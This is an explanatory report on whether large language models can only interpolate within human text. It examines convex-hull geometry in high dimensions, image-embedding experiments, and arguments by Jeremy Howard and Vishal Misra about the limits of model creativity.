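# Interpolation and extrapolation in large language models: what convex-hull arguments about human text establish

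## What does it mean to say that a language model only interpolates?

Large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, are computer programs that continue text. They learn first from an enormous body of human writing. A common objection is that a model that learned from human texts can only interpolate between them, so it can never go beyond what people have already thought. Some critics make this argument geometrically, treating every text as a point in space and holding that whatever the model writes falls inside the convex hull of the human texts, the region that those texts enclose.

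If the objection holds, language models may summarise, translate and assist, but they can't produce new science, and more computing power won't change that. The objection is hard to judge because people use "interpolate" for at least four different properties.

### How a language model learns

A language model reads and writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. For any stretch of text it computes a probability for every token that might come next. Vishal Misra, a computer scientist at Columbia University, explains this with the word "protein" in the podcast episode The a16z Show's *What's Missing Between LLMs and AGI* (2026). Out of some 50,000 tokens, nearly all get a probability close to zero after "protein", while "synthesis" and "shake" get a substantial one. If the program picks "shake", the next set of probabilities favours gyms and exercise; if it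 picks "synthesis", biology. The program adds its pick to the text and computes again. The probability of a whole text of $T$ tokens is therefore a product of single steps:

$$P(x_1,\dots,x_T)=\prod_{t=1}^{T}P(x_t\mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

The model is a neural network, a long formula with billions of adjustable numbers. Developers first train it on the human corpus, a body of human-written text. At each position in the text, the network predicts the next token, and the training procedure adjusts the numbers to raise $P$, the probability the network gives to the token that actually came next. Training lowers the loss, which is the average of $-\log P$ over all those tokens. The value of $-\log P$ is 0 for a token the network gave a probability of 1, and about 4.6 for a token it gave a probability of 0.01.

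Predicting the next word well takes a lot of knowledge. In *The Dangerous Illusion of AI Coding?*, an interview on Machine Learning Street Talk, Jeremy Howard (2026) gives the example of a sentence about something that the US president of 1956 vetoed. To predict the name that follows, a model needs to have learned who held the office, that there are presidents, that groups of people have leaders, and that there are people. Howard helped establish the method of training a model on general text and then specialising it, and he expected from the start that prediction would force a network to build such layers of abstraction.

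A language model converts each token into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents it. Two numbers specify a point on a sheet of paper, and several thousand numbers specify a point in a space with several thousand dimensions. Whole texts and the network's intermediate states can also be represented as points in this way. All geometric claims about language models depend on this representation. Different models, and different layers of the same model, assign different numbers, so a text's position depends on the model and layer chosen.

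A base model is a language model trained only to predict text. Developers then train it further on example answers that people wrote. They also have people rank several answers to the same question, train a second model to predict those rankings, and adjust the language model towards answers that the second model scores highly, with a penalty for drifting too far from where it started. Some later training replaces human judgement with a verifier, such as a proof checker or a test suite, that checks whether an answer is right. The objection about interpolation applies most directly to the base model, since it learned everything from the corpus.

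### The convex hull

Take some points $x_1,\dots,x_N$. Their convex hull is the set of all weighted averages of them, with weights that are non-negative and sum to one:

$$\operatorname{conv}(x_1,\dots,x_N)=\Big\{\sum_{i=1}^{N}\lambda_i x_i \;:\; \lambda_i\ge 0,\ \ \sum_{i=1}^{N}\lambda_i=1\Big\}$$

On a flat board with a nail at each point, the hull is the area inside a rubber band stretched around the nails. If the nails are at (0, 0), (4, 0) and (0, 4), the hull is the triangle between them. The point (1, 1) is in the hull because it is a weighted average of the nails, with weights of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. The point (4, 4) is outside because the only weights that reach it and sum to one are −1, 1 and 1, and negative weights are not allowed. The same test works in higher dimensions, where the hull can't be drawn. *Modeling Generalization in Machine Learning* (2020) describes how a computer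 searches for suitable weights, and if there are none, the point lies outside.

In this example, a point inside the hull can be new, since no nail stands at (1, 1) and most of the hull contains no data. A point can also be outside the hull even when each of its coordinates occurs in the data. The point (4, 4) is outside, although some nails have 4 as their first coordinate and others have it as their second.

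### Four meanings of "interpolation"

The first meaning is hull membership. Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, define interpolation as a new point lying in the convex hull of the existing ones, and extrapolation as any other case. From here on, this report uses both words in this sense unless otherwise stated. The definition extends an older usage. In the 1940s, Andrey Kolmogorov and Norbert Wiener wrote about series of measurements over time, where interpolating meant inferring a value between two observations and extrapolating meant predicting the future. Machine learning researchers adopted the words without agreeing on definitions. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* (2020) also uses the hull definition, and describes it in a footnote as somewhat surprising that the field's literature had no existing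 one. "Extrapolation" was also used loosely in that literature for any strong ability to generalise.

Machine-learning researchers also use the term "interpolation regime" to mean that a model has zero error on its training data. Balestriero and colleagues warn against confusing this exact fit with lying inside the convex hull. For example, the parabola $y=4x(\pi-x)/\pi^2$ passes through three points of a sine wave, with height 0 at $x=0$, 1 at $x=\pi/2$ and 0 at $x=\pi$. At $x=\pi/4$, inside the range of the data, the parabola gives 0.75 where the sine wave has 0.71. At $x=2\pi$, outside that range, it gives −8 where the sine wave has 0. Both values come from the same exact fit, which describes only how the model handles its training points, not whether a new point lies inside their hull.

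A language model doesn't fit its training text exactly. If the corpus contains both "protein shake" and "protein synthesis" after the same words, the model can't give both "shake" and "synthesis" probability 1. *I am, myself, a lossy compression*, a post on Princeton University's AI blog, says a trained model can approximately reconstruct its training data, and attributes its ability to answer new questions to the same lossy compression.

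Other people use "interpolation" in a probabilistic sense. They treat the corpus as a sample from a training distribution, and say a model is interpolating when it handles texts that are likely under that distribution. "Out of distribution" then means unlikely under it, which is weaker than impossible. A distribution's support is the set of outputs to which it gives more than zero probability. A language model's support includes nearly every possible output, because the last step of the computation gives every token in the vocabulary some probability, however small.

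Whether a point lies inside the convex hull of the data need not indicate how likely it is. Suppose the data are spread evenly around the rim of a circle. The centre lies inside the hull, but the distribution never produces it. A new draw from the rim is as typical as a point can be, yet it lies outside the hull of all earlier draws unless it repeats one of them. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* uses the same example to explain why even in-distribution data can require extrapolation.

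Recombination, the loosest of the four meanings, is a new arrangement of elements that each occurred in the training data. The point (4, 4) is a recombination because it takes one coordinate from (4, 0) and the other from (0, 4), but it lies outside the hull. So a model that "only recombines" may still extrapolate. The strength of the criticism also depends on the size of the pieces, which few critics specify precisely. If the pieces are letters, every future English book is a recombination, but if they are long phrases, most new paragraphs are not, because they contain phrases absent from the training data. *Measuring LLM Novelty As The Frontier Of Original And High-Quality Output* (2025) applies this idea by looking for word sequences in a model's output that do not occur in its training data.

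### Creativity and the limits of human ability

The debate takes much of its vocabulary from the cognitive scientist Margaret Boden, who distinguished three kinds of creativity. Combinational creativity puts familiar ideas together in an unfamiliar way, as a fresh metaphor does. Exploratory creativity finds something new within an accepted style or set of rules, such as a new opening in chess. Transformational creativity changes the rules to allow ideas that the old ones excluded, as nineteenth-century geometers did when they dropped Euclid's axiom about parallel lines. Sceptics usually accept that language models have combinational creativity but deny that they have the transformational kind. Boden's "conceptual spaces", however, consist of rules and conventions rather than embeddings, and there is no obvious way to take a weighted average of two rules or conventions. So even if a model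 stays inside a hull, a further argument is needed to show that it cannot transform a conceptual space. Franceschelli and Musolesi, in *On the Creativity of AI Agents*, observe that verdicts on whether these systems are creative depend heavily on the definitions and tests people choose.

The human cognitive envelope is a separate yardstick, defined for each task as the best performance that any human can reach. For chess it is the play of the strongest player alive, and for proving theorems it is what the best mathematicians can do with the time and tools the comparison allows.

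Producing text outside the hull of human texts is different from exceeding the envelope of human performance. A pocket calculator that multiplies two twelve-digit numbers in a thousandth of a second far exceeds human mental arithmetic, yet its output contains only the ten familiar digits. A page of random characters is unlike anything in the human corpus, and most ways of mapping texts to points would place it far from human writing, but anyone with a keyboard can produce one. The objection to language models assumes that leaving the hull and exceeding the envelope always go together.

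### The argument, strong and weak

Stated so that each step can be checked, the strong argument runs:

1. Human texts are points in a space.
2. A language model's outputs stay inside the convex hull of those points.
3. Ideas beyond human thought lie outside that hull.

Therefore a language model cannot produce ideas beyond human thought.

Kimuya, Mwadulo and Kinyua (2026) make this claim in *The Novelty Horizon, H_N*, writing that a model's novelty "is limited to interpolation within the convex hull of the training corpus".

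The conclusion follows if all three premises are true of the same space, but that condition is hard to meet. Premise 1 is easy to satisfy, because any embedding turns texts into points, but the shape of the hull, and so whether premise 2 could be true, depends on the embedding. Premise 2 is a claim about how the network computes and about the geometry of spaces with thousands of dimensions, where intuitions based on the rubber band may fail.

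The argument depends most on premise 3, which gets the least attention. The hull of the three nails contained (1, 1), where there was no nail. A hull of human texts would likewise contain positions that no human text occupies, and premise 3 requires that none of those positions holds an idea beyond human thought. "Beyond human thought" may mean that no one has had the idea yet, or that no one could have it. On the first reading, a single useful theorem at an unoccupied position inside the hull would refute the premise. On the second, the premise is about the limits of human thought, and it would need some reason why human ability should end exactly where the weighted averages of human texts do.

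Many people who say that models only interpolate hold something more modest, which can stand without any of this:

> A language model's reliability falls with distance from its training data.

Engineers relied on a version of this weaker argument long before language models. The practice of trusting a neural network only for inputs inside the convex hull of its training data goes back to Pierre Courrieu in 1994, according to *An Extended Validity Domain for Constraint Learning* (2024). Balestriero and colleagues dispute the view, which they describe as common wisdom, that an algorithm performs worse when it extrapolates than when it interpolates.

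The weaker argument is about degree. It allows that a model may sometimes produce something far from its corpus and get it right, so one brilliant output would refute the strong argument but not the weaker one. The weaker argument needs a measure of distance that is fixed before anyone looks at the results, because otherwise a critic can classify every success as near the corpus and every failure as far from it.

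### Jeremy Howard: a curve beyond its data

In the March 2026 interview, Howard rejects the slogan that language models are not creative. He says that combining remembered things in interesting ways is one good route to creativity, and that the models are quite good at it. But he argues that they can't move outside the training distribution, because they are like a curve fitted to data on a flat graph, only in many more dimensions. Beyond the area the data cover, such a curve shoots off in wild directions.

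The parabola through three points of a sine wave behaves as Howard describes, and by $x=3\pi$ it has reached −24. It fails because a parabola is the wrong form of curve. Fitting $A\sin x$ to the same three points gives $A=1$, which is correct everywhere. How well a fitted function does beyond the data depends on whether its form matches the process that produced them. Howard's picture therefore shows that good performance inside the data does not guarantee good performance outside. Whether a large network has learned something like the parabola or something like the sine depends on the network, and the answer may well differ between subjects.

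Howard first makes the strong argument, that extrapolation is something "that type of mathematical model can't do", but within a few words he retreats to the weaker one, that "it can do it, but it won't do it well". He supports the weaker argument from daily experience. His work is research and development, often on things nobody has built before, and several times a day he sees a model go from very clever to "worse than stupid", getting basic facts about how the world works wrong. He takes this as the sign that the model is working outside its training data. His experience deserves weight because he says a model now types perhaps 90% of his code. His diagnosis is less secure, because he makes it after the failure, and a model that lacked context Howard had in his head would look much the same from the outside.

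Howard's main example is a compiler, a program that translates source code into instructions a machine can run. Anthropic had its model Claude write a compiler for the programming language C in another language, Rust, without access to the source code of any existing compiler. Howard says Anthropic presented this as a "clean room" job, meaning work done without sight of earlier solutions, and he thinks that misreads how the models work. He says the training data included many copies of LLVM, the compiler framework that Chris Lattner created, along with the many compilers that other programmers have built on it. In his view, converting that knowledge to Rust is an interpolation between "Rust things" and "building compiler things". As evidence, he reports that Lattner told him Claude's compiler copies parts of LLVM, including a design choice that Lattner now regards as a mistake and that no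 other compiler shares.

A shared mistake is good evidence of descent, and scholars of old manuscripts use such mistakes to work out which copy came from which. Here the evidence is second-hand, from Howard's account of a conversation. Even if the account is accurate, it shows only that parts of one program derive from one source, which is closer to copying than to averaging. It does not show where the rest came from. Tim Scarfe, the interviewer, argued that a verifier was steering the work, because Claude had a large set of tests to run after every change. Howard replied that the model hardly needed the tests, because plenty of existing software already passed them. That is a fair answer for a C compiler, but it would not apply to a problem that no person or existing software had solved.

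Howard calls the result of such a process a "nonlinear average point" in the training data. A convex hull contains only ordinary weighted averages, so a nonlinear average can fall outside it. For example, suppose one text is at (1, 0) and another is at (0, 1), both on a circle of radius 1 around the origin. Their hull is the straight line segment between them, which includes their ordinary average, (0.5, 0.5). The point halfway along the arc between them is about (0.71, 0.71), which is outside the hull. If "interpolating" includes blends that follow curves, the same output can be interpolation in Howard's sense and extrapolation in the geometric sense. Howard never mentions a hull, and his position does not need premise 2.

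He also concedes that "we don't really know yet" what the limits are, because the training distribution is so big and there are so many ways to interpolate within it. He suggests that Boden might be shocked at how far combination can go when it draws on all of recorded human knowledge. In March 2026, he reported what mathematicians had told him about the recently solved Erdős problems, which belong to a large collection of questions that the mathematician Paul Erdős left behind. They said that the solutions known by then mixed closely related results, without "sparks of insight".

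### Vishal Misra: the known manifold

Misra reaches a similar limit from a mathematical model of what the networks do. He imagines a table with a row for every possible prompt and a column for every token, where each row holds the probabilities of the next token. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and prompts of up to 8,000 tokens, the number of rows has more than 37,000 digits. No network can store a table that large. But most of the prompts are gibberish that no one will ever type, and most entries in the remaining rows are close to zero, so a network can store a compressed version and approximate the rows it never saw.

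Misra has studied most closely how the model fills in those rows. On The a16z Show, he described an early experiment with GPT-3, OpenAI's model of 2020. He invented a small formal language for querying a database of cricket statistics, and because it was new, it could not have been in the training data. When he showed the model a question with its translation, the model at first gave the tokens of the new language very low probabilities. The probabilities rose with each further example, and when he then asked a new question, those of the right tokens were close to 100%. This looked to Misra like Bayesian inference, which revises the probability of each hypothesis in light of new evidence.

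To test the idea, Misra and his colleagues trained small networks from scratch in what they call Bayesian wind tunnels, tasks with far too many cases to memorise but simple enough for them to calculate the correct probabilities by hand. The transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, matched the correct answer to within a thousandth of a bit. Other types of network did worse, and the simplest failed altogether.

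In this debate, a "manifold" is a curved surface with fewer dimensions than the space around it, on or near which real data are thought to lie. Misra uses the word for the reduced picture of the world that people have worked out and written down, and he describes the limit on models in terms of it. In his account, a model moves confidently on that surface but produces confident nonsense when it strays off it. In October 2025, on the podcast episode *Columbia CS Professor* (2025), he said that models navigate a "known Bayesian manifold" while artificial general intelligence would create new ones: "right now these models navigate, they do not create." A few days later, in *Language models*, Misra (2025) allowed that a model can connect existing results creatively, but said it cannot create a new conceptual structure, such as Einstein's relativity.

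"Manifold" is used both as a metaphor and as a mathematical term, and the two uses do not always agree. In the strict mathematical sense, a manifold may not describe how models store words. *Token Embeddings Violate the Manifold Hypothesis* tests the idea statistically on several open models and rejects it. A curved surface also differs from a convex hull, because moving along the surface takes a point out of the hull of its neighbours, as the arc of the circle did. Misra, like Howard, is therefore defending something other than premise 2.

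Misra's claim might be stated more exactly using Bayes' rule, under which a hypothesis that starts with probability zero stays at zero whatever the evidence. If training gave some way of describing the world zero probability, no prompt could lead the model to adopt it. Misra does not put it this way, but this would explain why a perfect reasoner might be stuck on an old surface. It is hard to know what a trained model has ruled out. GPT-3 had not ruled out the cricket language, even though that language was in no text anywhere.

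Misra (2026), in *Shannon Got AI This Far. Kolmogorov Shows Where It Stops*, states the limit differently. The digits of π look random to anyone who studies only their statistics, yet a very short program produces them all by adding up $4(1-\tfrac13+\tfrac15-\tfrac17+\cdots)$. Claude Shannon's measure of information captures the apparent randomness, while Andrey Kolmogorov's captures the simplicity of the source, because it is the length of the shortest program that produces the digits. Misra argues that deep learning learns the outputs and never the program behind them. His own wind tunnels are hard to reconcile with this, since a network that gets the right probabilities on cases too numerous to memorise has presumably learned some procedure for computing them. He could answer that the researchers chose the family of problems, and that the network learned to reason within that family without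 having to invent another.

Misra's reply to an apparent counterexample shows how much "navigating" can include. In early March 2026, the computer scientist Donald Knuth reported that language models had helped him with an open problem about Hamiltonian cycles, which are round trips through a network that visit every point exactly once. Asked whether this was a sign of generality, Misra told The a16z Show that it confirmed his view. He said the models had already learned manifolds that represented the relevant mathematics well, so they could find the right connection with enough computing power, and that Knuth himself had turned their solutions into a proof.

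## How often does a new data point fall inside the convex hull of the old ones?

Ordinary new data rarely falls inside the convex hull of earlier data, but premise 2 of the strong argument confines a language model's outputs to the hull of the human corpus. In a space with more than a few dozen dimensions, a new photograph almost always falls outside the hull of earlier photographs. For idealised data, mathematicians have calculated how many earlier points are needed before a new one is likely to fall inside their hull, and the numbers are enormous.

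### Why new points fall outside

Suppose a clinic has measured the heights of 99 people. The hull of these heights is the range from the shortest to the tallest, so a hundredth person from the same population has a 2% chance of falling outside it, by being the shortest or tallest of the hundred. If the clinic measures 100 unrelated things about each person, the newcomer has a 98% chance of being within range on each one, but only a $0.98^{100}$, or about 13%, chance of being within range on all of them. With 1,000 measurements, that chance is about 2 in a billion.

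These figures are still too high. The separate ranges form a box, and the hull fills only part of it, just as the triangle between the three nails fills only half of its square. A point lies outside the hull if it is more extreme than every data point in at least one direction. The box covers only the directions of the individual measurements, but any weighted combination of them, such as height minus twice the arm span, is another direction in which the newcomer could fall outside the hull.

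*Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* gives the related reason that most of a high-dimensional solid's volume lies close to its surface. Shrinking a ball's radius by 1% leaves $0.99^d$ of its volume, where $d$ is the number of dimensions. That is 37% at $d=100$ and 0.004% at $d=1{,}000$. So nearly every random point in a 1,000-dimensional ball lies just under the surface, where a hull's flat faces leave gaps between the hull and the ball's curved surface.

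With fewer data points than dimensions, the hull has no volume. Even three points in a room lie on a plane, and a fourth random point will almost surely fall outside it. *Modeling Generalization in Machine Learning* concludes that computing the hull is useless in this situation, since a new point will almost never fall inside it.

### How many points would be enough?

The theorem people usually cite here comes from Bárány and Füredi (1988), *On the shape of the convex hull of random points*. They picked $n$ points uniformly at random from a $d$-dimensional ball and asked whether none lies inside the convex hull of the others. As $d$ grows, the probability of this tends to 1 if $n$ is $2^{d/2}d^{-\varepsilon}$, and to 0 if $n$ is $2^{d/2}d^{3/4+\varepsilon}$, for any fixed $\varepsilon>0$. The change therefore happens near $2^{d/2}$, which is about $10^{15}$ points at $d=100$ and about $3\times10^{150}$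 at $d=1{,}000$.

Balestriero and colleagues restate the theorem as the claim that the probability of a single new point lying inside the hull of $N$ earlier points tends to 1 when $N$ is above $2^{d/2}/d$ and to 0 when it is below. This claim is false, and it isn't part of the original theorem. Far more than $2^{d/2}/d$ earlier points are needed before a new point is likely to fall inside their hull.

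An argument from György Elekes, whose 1986 paper Bárány and Füredi cite, shows why. Take a ball of radius 1 around the origin, with data points $p_1,\dots,p_n$ inside it. For each $p_i$, draw the smaller ball whose diameter is the line from the origin to $p_i$. Its radius is at most 1/2, so it fills at most $2^{-d}$ of the large ball. A point $x$ lies outside this smaller ball exactly when $x\cdot p_i < x\cdot x$, which means that $x$ reaches further than $p_i$ in the direction of $x$. If $x$ lies outside all the smaller balls, it reaches further in that direction than every data point, so it is outside the hull. The smaller balls therefore cover the hull, and for a new uniform point $x$

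$$P\big(x\in\operatorname{conv}(p_1,\dots,p_n)\big)\le \frac{n}{2^d}.$$

At $d=100$ and $n=2^{50}$, the chance that a new point falls inside the convex hull is at most $2^{-50}$, less than 1 in $10^{15}$. Under the restated theorem, that chance would tend to 1 at this sample size. A 50% chance requires at least $2^{99}$ points, about $6\times10^{29}$.

The same bound explains the $2^{d/2}$. Each of the $n$ points has a chance of at most $n/2^d$ of lying inside the hull of the others, so the expected number that do is at most $n^2/2^d$, which stays below one until $n$ reaches $2^{d/2}$. Similarly, in the birthday problem, two people in a room of 23 probably share a birthday, although any particular person probably shares theirs with nobody.

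The real requirement for one new point is higher still. Bonnet, Kabluchko and Turchi (2019), in *Phase transition for the volume of high-dimensional random polytopes*, proved that in the limit of high dimension

$$n\approx\Big(\frac{d}{2x}\Big)^{d/2}\quad\text{gives}\quad P(\text{inside})\approx e^{-x}.$$

For an even chance, $x=\ln 2\approx0.69$, and the formula gives more than $10^{90}$ points at $d=100$ and more than $10^{1{,}400}$ at $d=1{,}000$. By comparison, the observable universe has about $10^{80}$ atoms. The error in the 2021 restatement therefore made that paper's conclusion look weaker than it is.

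The exact numbers depend heavily on the assumption that points are spread evenly through a ball, which nobody thinks is true of texts. For a bell-curve (Gaussian) distribution, the number of points needed grows more slowly, but still exponentially. In simulations by Balestriero and colleagues, a new Gaussian point had an even chance of falling inside the hull of about 10 earlier ones in two dimensions, and of about 250 in seven. The number needed nearly doubled with each added dimension.

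### Why the centre is easy to enclose

The centre of the data behaves quite differently. In the early 1960s, the mathematician J. G. Wendel worked out the probability that $n$ random points enclose it. Hayakawa, Lyons and Oberhauser (2021), in *Estimating the probability that a given vector is in the convex hull*, give his formula for any distribution that is symmetric about the origin, provided that any $d$ of the points are almost surely linearly independent:

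$$P\big(0\in\operatorname{conv}(X_1,\dots,X_n)\big)=2^{-(n-1)}\sum_{k=d}^{n-1}\binom{n-1}{k}$$

The right-hand side equals the probability of at least $d$ heads in $n-1$ tosses of a fair coin. When $n=2d$, exactly one of heads and tails comes up at least $d$ times in the $2d-1$ tosses, so by symmetry the probability is one half. In 100 dimensions, 200 random points have an even chance of enclosing the centre, and 300 points fail to enclose it about 3 times in a billion. In 1,000 dimensions, an even chance takes 2,000 points.

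The result is similar for lopsided data. According to *Hypercontractivity Meets Random Convex Hulls* (2022), the hull of points drawn from any log-concave distribution has at least an even chance of containing the mean once there are about 8.2 points per dimension. Log-concave distributions include the bell curve and the uniform distribution over any convex solid.

Hayakawa and colleagues proved a rule that covers both the centre and the typical newcomer. Take a point $\theta$ and consider every flat cut through it. The Tukey depth $\alpha$ of $\theta$ is the smallest share of the probability that lies on one side of such a cut, with the cut itself included. If $N$ is the number of random points needed for at least an even chance of enclosing $\theta$, then for any distribution

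$$\tfrac12\le\alpha N\le 3d+1.$$

For Gaussian data, the centre has a depth of 1/2, because every cut through it splits the probability evenly. A typical draw in 100 dimensions lies about 10 standard deviations from the centre, since the squared deviations along the 100 axes add up to about 100. The cut at that distance leaves about $8\times10^{-24}$ of the probability on its far side. By the rule, enclosing this typical point takes between $6\times10^{22}$ and $4\times10^{25}$ data points, compared with 200 for the centre.

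Bonnet and colleagues quote a result that the convex hull of randomly chosen corners of a $d$-dimensional cube starts to fill nearly the whole cube once there are more than about $1.21^d$ of them, which is a few hundred million at $d=100$. But a new random corner still falls outside the hull unless it exactly repeats an old one, no matter how many have already been chosen. In high dimensions, a hull contains averages of the data but misses typical new points. For example, the average of a thousand photographs lies inside their hull, but it is a grey blur that doesn't look like any of them.

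### Tests on real images

In 2021, many researchers explained the success of neural networks by their ability to interpolate. Balestriero and colleagues set out to show that this explanation could not be right under the hull definition. They anticipated the obvious objection that only a few dimensions might matter, because real images fill a tiny part of the space of possible pixel patterns and may lie on a surface with few dimensions.

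New points on a low-dimensional surface can still fall outside the hull of the old ones if the surface is curved. The parabola $y=x^2$ is one-dimensional, because a single number locates each point on it. But the line segment between any two of its points lies above the curve, so a new point on the parabola is always outside the hull of the others, however many there are. The researchers simulated a one-dimensional path that winds between the corners of a solid in up to seven dimensions. The data needed for a fixed chance of interpolation grew exponentially with the dimension of the smallest flat space containing the whole path. When they put Gaussian data in a flat four-dimensional slice of a larger space, the dimension of the larger space did not affect how much data they needed.

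For real data, they used MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR (small colour pictures) and ImageNet (about a million training photographs). They passed the images through ResNet18, an image-recognition network that turns each one into an embedding of 512 numbers. They randomly chose 10, 20 or 30 of those numbers and counted the test images inside the hull of the training images. For comparison, they repeated the count with a random linear projection of the pixels, which involves no learning.

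| Images | Embedding | 10 dimensions | 20 dimensions | 30 dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | ResNet18, trained on ImageNet | 90% | 26% | 1% |
| ImageNet | random projection | 81% | 48% | 22% |
| CIFAR | ResNet18, trained on ImageNet | 92% | 21% | 0% |
| CIFAR | random projection | 89% | 41% | 15% |
| MNIST | ResNet18, trained on ImageNet | 95% | 52% | 14% |
| MNIST | random projection | 83% | 12% | 0% |

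The share of test images inside the hull at 30 dimensions is an upper bound on the share at the full 512. If a set of weights reproduces all 512 numbers of a test image, the same weights reproduce any 30 of them, so an image inside the hull at 512 dimensions is also inside at 30. Training did not reliably bring test images inside the hull. It helped with the digits, but at 30 dimensions it left more of the photographs outside than a random projection did.

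The same researchers warn against judging by eye whether a point is inside the hull. They used eight popular methods to make two-dimensional maps of all the corners of a high-dimensional cube. Each corner is outside the hull of the rest, but the maps placed many of them in the middle of the others. Two-dimensional pictures of text embeddings may mislead in the same way when they show a new text among its neighbours.

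A point outside the hull can still be very close to it. In *Deep Learning Generalization and the Convex Hull of Training Sets*, Yousefzadeh (2021) measured this distance for CIFAR-10, a standard ten-class version of CIFAR, by computing the nearest point to each test image in the hull of the 50,000 training images. Every test image was outside the hull, the farthest by about 3,500 units. For comparison, the distance between two training images averages 4,838 units and ranges from 701 to 13,621.

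These distances are too large to dismiss as noise. The change needed to bring an image into the hull also altered the object, not just the background. But random points would lie much farther from a hull than the test images do. Yousefzadeh describes the task as extrapolation "to a moderate degree", and distinguishes it from leaving the scope of the training data altogether, as when a network trained on pictures of shoes has to find tumours in a scan.

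Networks classify most of these test images correctly, so they don't fail just because an image lies outside the hull. In a follow-up, *Over-parameterization*, Yousefzadeh (2022) argues that a model needs more parameters than it takes to fit the training data to control the shape of its decision boundaries outside the hull. Many boundaries then agree inside the hull but differ outside it, and the training method determines which one the model learns. Howard's fitted curve, which shoots off beyond its data, is one possible outcome.

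*On the evolution of the concept of probability* (2026) still defends the older view, inferring from the universal approximation theorem that "a network knows nothing outside the support of the data". The theorem guarantees that, for any continuous function on a closed, bounded region, some neural network matches it there as closely as one likes. It guarantees nothing outside the region, but this doesn't show that the network fails there. The region also need not be the data's hull; it could be much larger and contain every test image.

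### Combining two known features

Recombining familiar features can also put a point outside the hull, even in two dimensions, as the point (4, 4) did in the nail example. Suppose each text has two scores, where the first is 1 if the text is in verse, the second is 1 if it is about tax law, and each is 0 otherwise. A small corpus contains a prose letter about gardening at (0, 0), a love poem at (1, 0) and a prose tax manual at (0, 1). A poem about tax law would be at (1, 1). The two scores of any weighted average of the three texts add up to at most 1, but the new poem's scores add up to 2, so it is outside the hull even though the corpus already contains both verse and tax law.

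The gap widens quickly as the number of features grows. With 20 such features, a corpus might contain one text with none of them and 20 texts with one each. There are $2^{20}$ possible combinations, more than a million, but the hull contains only the 21 already in the corpus.

A critic could fall back on the affine span, which allows negative weights as long as all the weights sum to one. The poem about tax law is in the affine span of the corpus because it equals the love poem plus the tax manual minus the gardening letter. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* deliberately uses such combinations, with a limit on how negative the weights may be, to prepare models for conditions more extreme than any in training. But the affine span places almost no limit on what a model can write. Three points not on one line span the plane, and $d+1$ points in general position span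 all of $d$-dimensional space. For a corpus with far more texts than the embedding has dimensions, the affine span leaves out only directions in which no human text varies.

### Interpolation along a curved surface

Defenders of the interpolation view can answer that they mean movement along the data manifold, from one known example towards its neighbours, rather than straight-line averages of pixels or words. The AI researcher François Chollet speaks of local generalisation. *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks* (Bonnasse-Gahot, 2022) summarises this position as holding that performance does not collapse at the edge of the hull, and that a model can still be error-prone at a point well inside the hull if that point is far from every training example.

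Bonnasse-Gahot accepts the geometry of high dimensions but thinks the 2021 tests computed the hull in the wrong space. His illustration uses two artificial neurons that respond to a single quantity, each with its own peak. Let their responses to an input $t$ be $e^{-t^2}$ and $e^{-(t-1)^2}$, and let the training examples be $t=0$ and $t=1$. A new input of $t=0.5$ lies midway between the training examples, so it is inside their hull. The neurons' responses are (1, 0.37) and (0.37, 1) for the training examples and (0.78, 0.78) for the new input. The hull of the two training responses is the line segment between them, which has its midpoint at (0.68, 0.68), so the new response is outside it.

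He used an autoencoder to recover the underlying quantities in real networks. An autoencoder is a network trained to reconstruct its input after passing it through a narrow layer. The networks he studied classified MNIST digits or CIFAR-10 pictures, and their last hidden layer had 128 units. He trained the autoencoder to compress those 128 activities into 2, 4, 8 or 16 numbers, fed the reconstructed activities back into the original network, and checked whether it still classified as well. Eight numbers were enough, and in some cases four, with better networks needing fewer. In that smaller space, the vast majority of test images were inside the convex hull of the training images.

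Yousefzadeh, by contrast, had found "no trace" of such a manifold in a trained network, since all CIFAR-10 test images stayed outside the hull even in its last 64-dimensional layer. The two results are compatible because Yousefzadeh used the 64 numbers as the network stores them, while the other result is about a handful of curved coordinates extracted from a similar layer.

It is less clear how much the second result explains. In very few dimensions, the convex hull of tens of thousands of training points will contain almost any new point. Even the random projections in the table, which were not fitted to the images, put more than 80% of test images inside the hull at 10 dimensions. The evidence for real structure is that the network stayed accurate with so few numbers. But these networks only had to distinguish ten classes, which may not require many numbers. A language model selects from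 tens of thousands of tokens, and in a corpus that covers law, chemistry and gossip, there is little reason to expect eight numbers to be enough.

Bonnasse-Gahot also found, more importantly for the debate, that accuracy on a test image rose with closeness to the training images, most markedly in the best networks, but had no obvious relation to the share of test images inside the hull. *Modeling Generalization in Machine Learning* notes that a point just outside the hull can be easier to predict than one inside it in a sparse region, although it predicts that points outside will be harder in most practical cases. These results support the weaker argument that reliability falls with distance from the training data, and they give the hull's boundary no special role.

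### The hull depends on the embedding

Stretching, rotating or shifting a space leaves hull membership unchanged, because the same weights still produce the same point. A nonlinear change of coordinates can change it. For example, the point halfway along the circular arc from (1, 0) to (0, 1), centered on the origin, is outside the hull of the two endpoints. If we describe the same points by their distance from the origin and their angle, the endpoints become (1, 0°) and (1, 90°), and the halfway point becomes (1, 45°), which is their average and therefore in their hull.

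Text allows even more choice of coordinates, since it has no natural ones. Suppose an embedding records only a text's word count. Then any text whose word count is between the lowest and highest in the corpus is inside the hull, whether it is gibberish or a proof that no mathematician has found.

At the other extreme is an embedding for texts of exactly $T$ tokens that has a separate coordinate for every token at every position, set to 1 where that token occurs there and to 0 elsewhere. Suppose we score every text by the number of positions at which it matches a new text that is not in the corpus. The new text scores $T$, and each text in the corpus scores at most $T-1$. A weighted average of the corpus also scores at most $T-1$, so it can't equal the new text. In this embedding, every text that is not already in the corpus therefore lies outside the hull, even if it differs from a corpus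 text by only one word.

Premise 1 is true in any embedding. But the argument also needs premises 2 and 3 to be true in the same embedding, and in these two extreme cases they aren't. If the embedding is a text's word count, premise 2 is true of nearly everything a model writes, but premise 3 is false because a text expressing an idea beyond human thought can be any length. If the embedding has one coordinate for each token at each position, premise 3 is true because every idea that nobody has written down is outside the hull, but premise 2 is false as soon as the model writes an original sentence.

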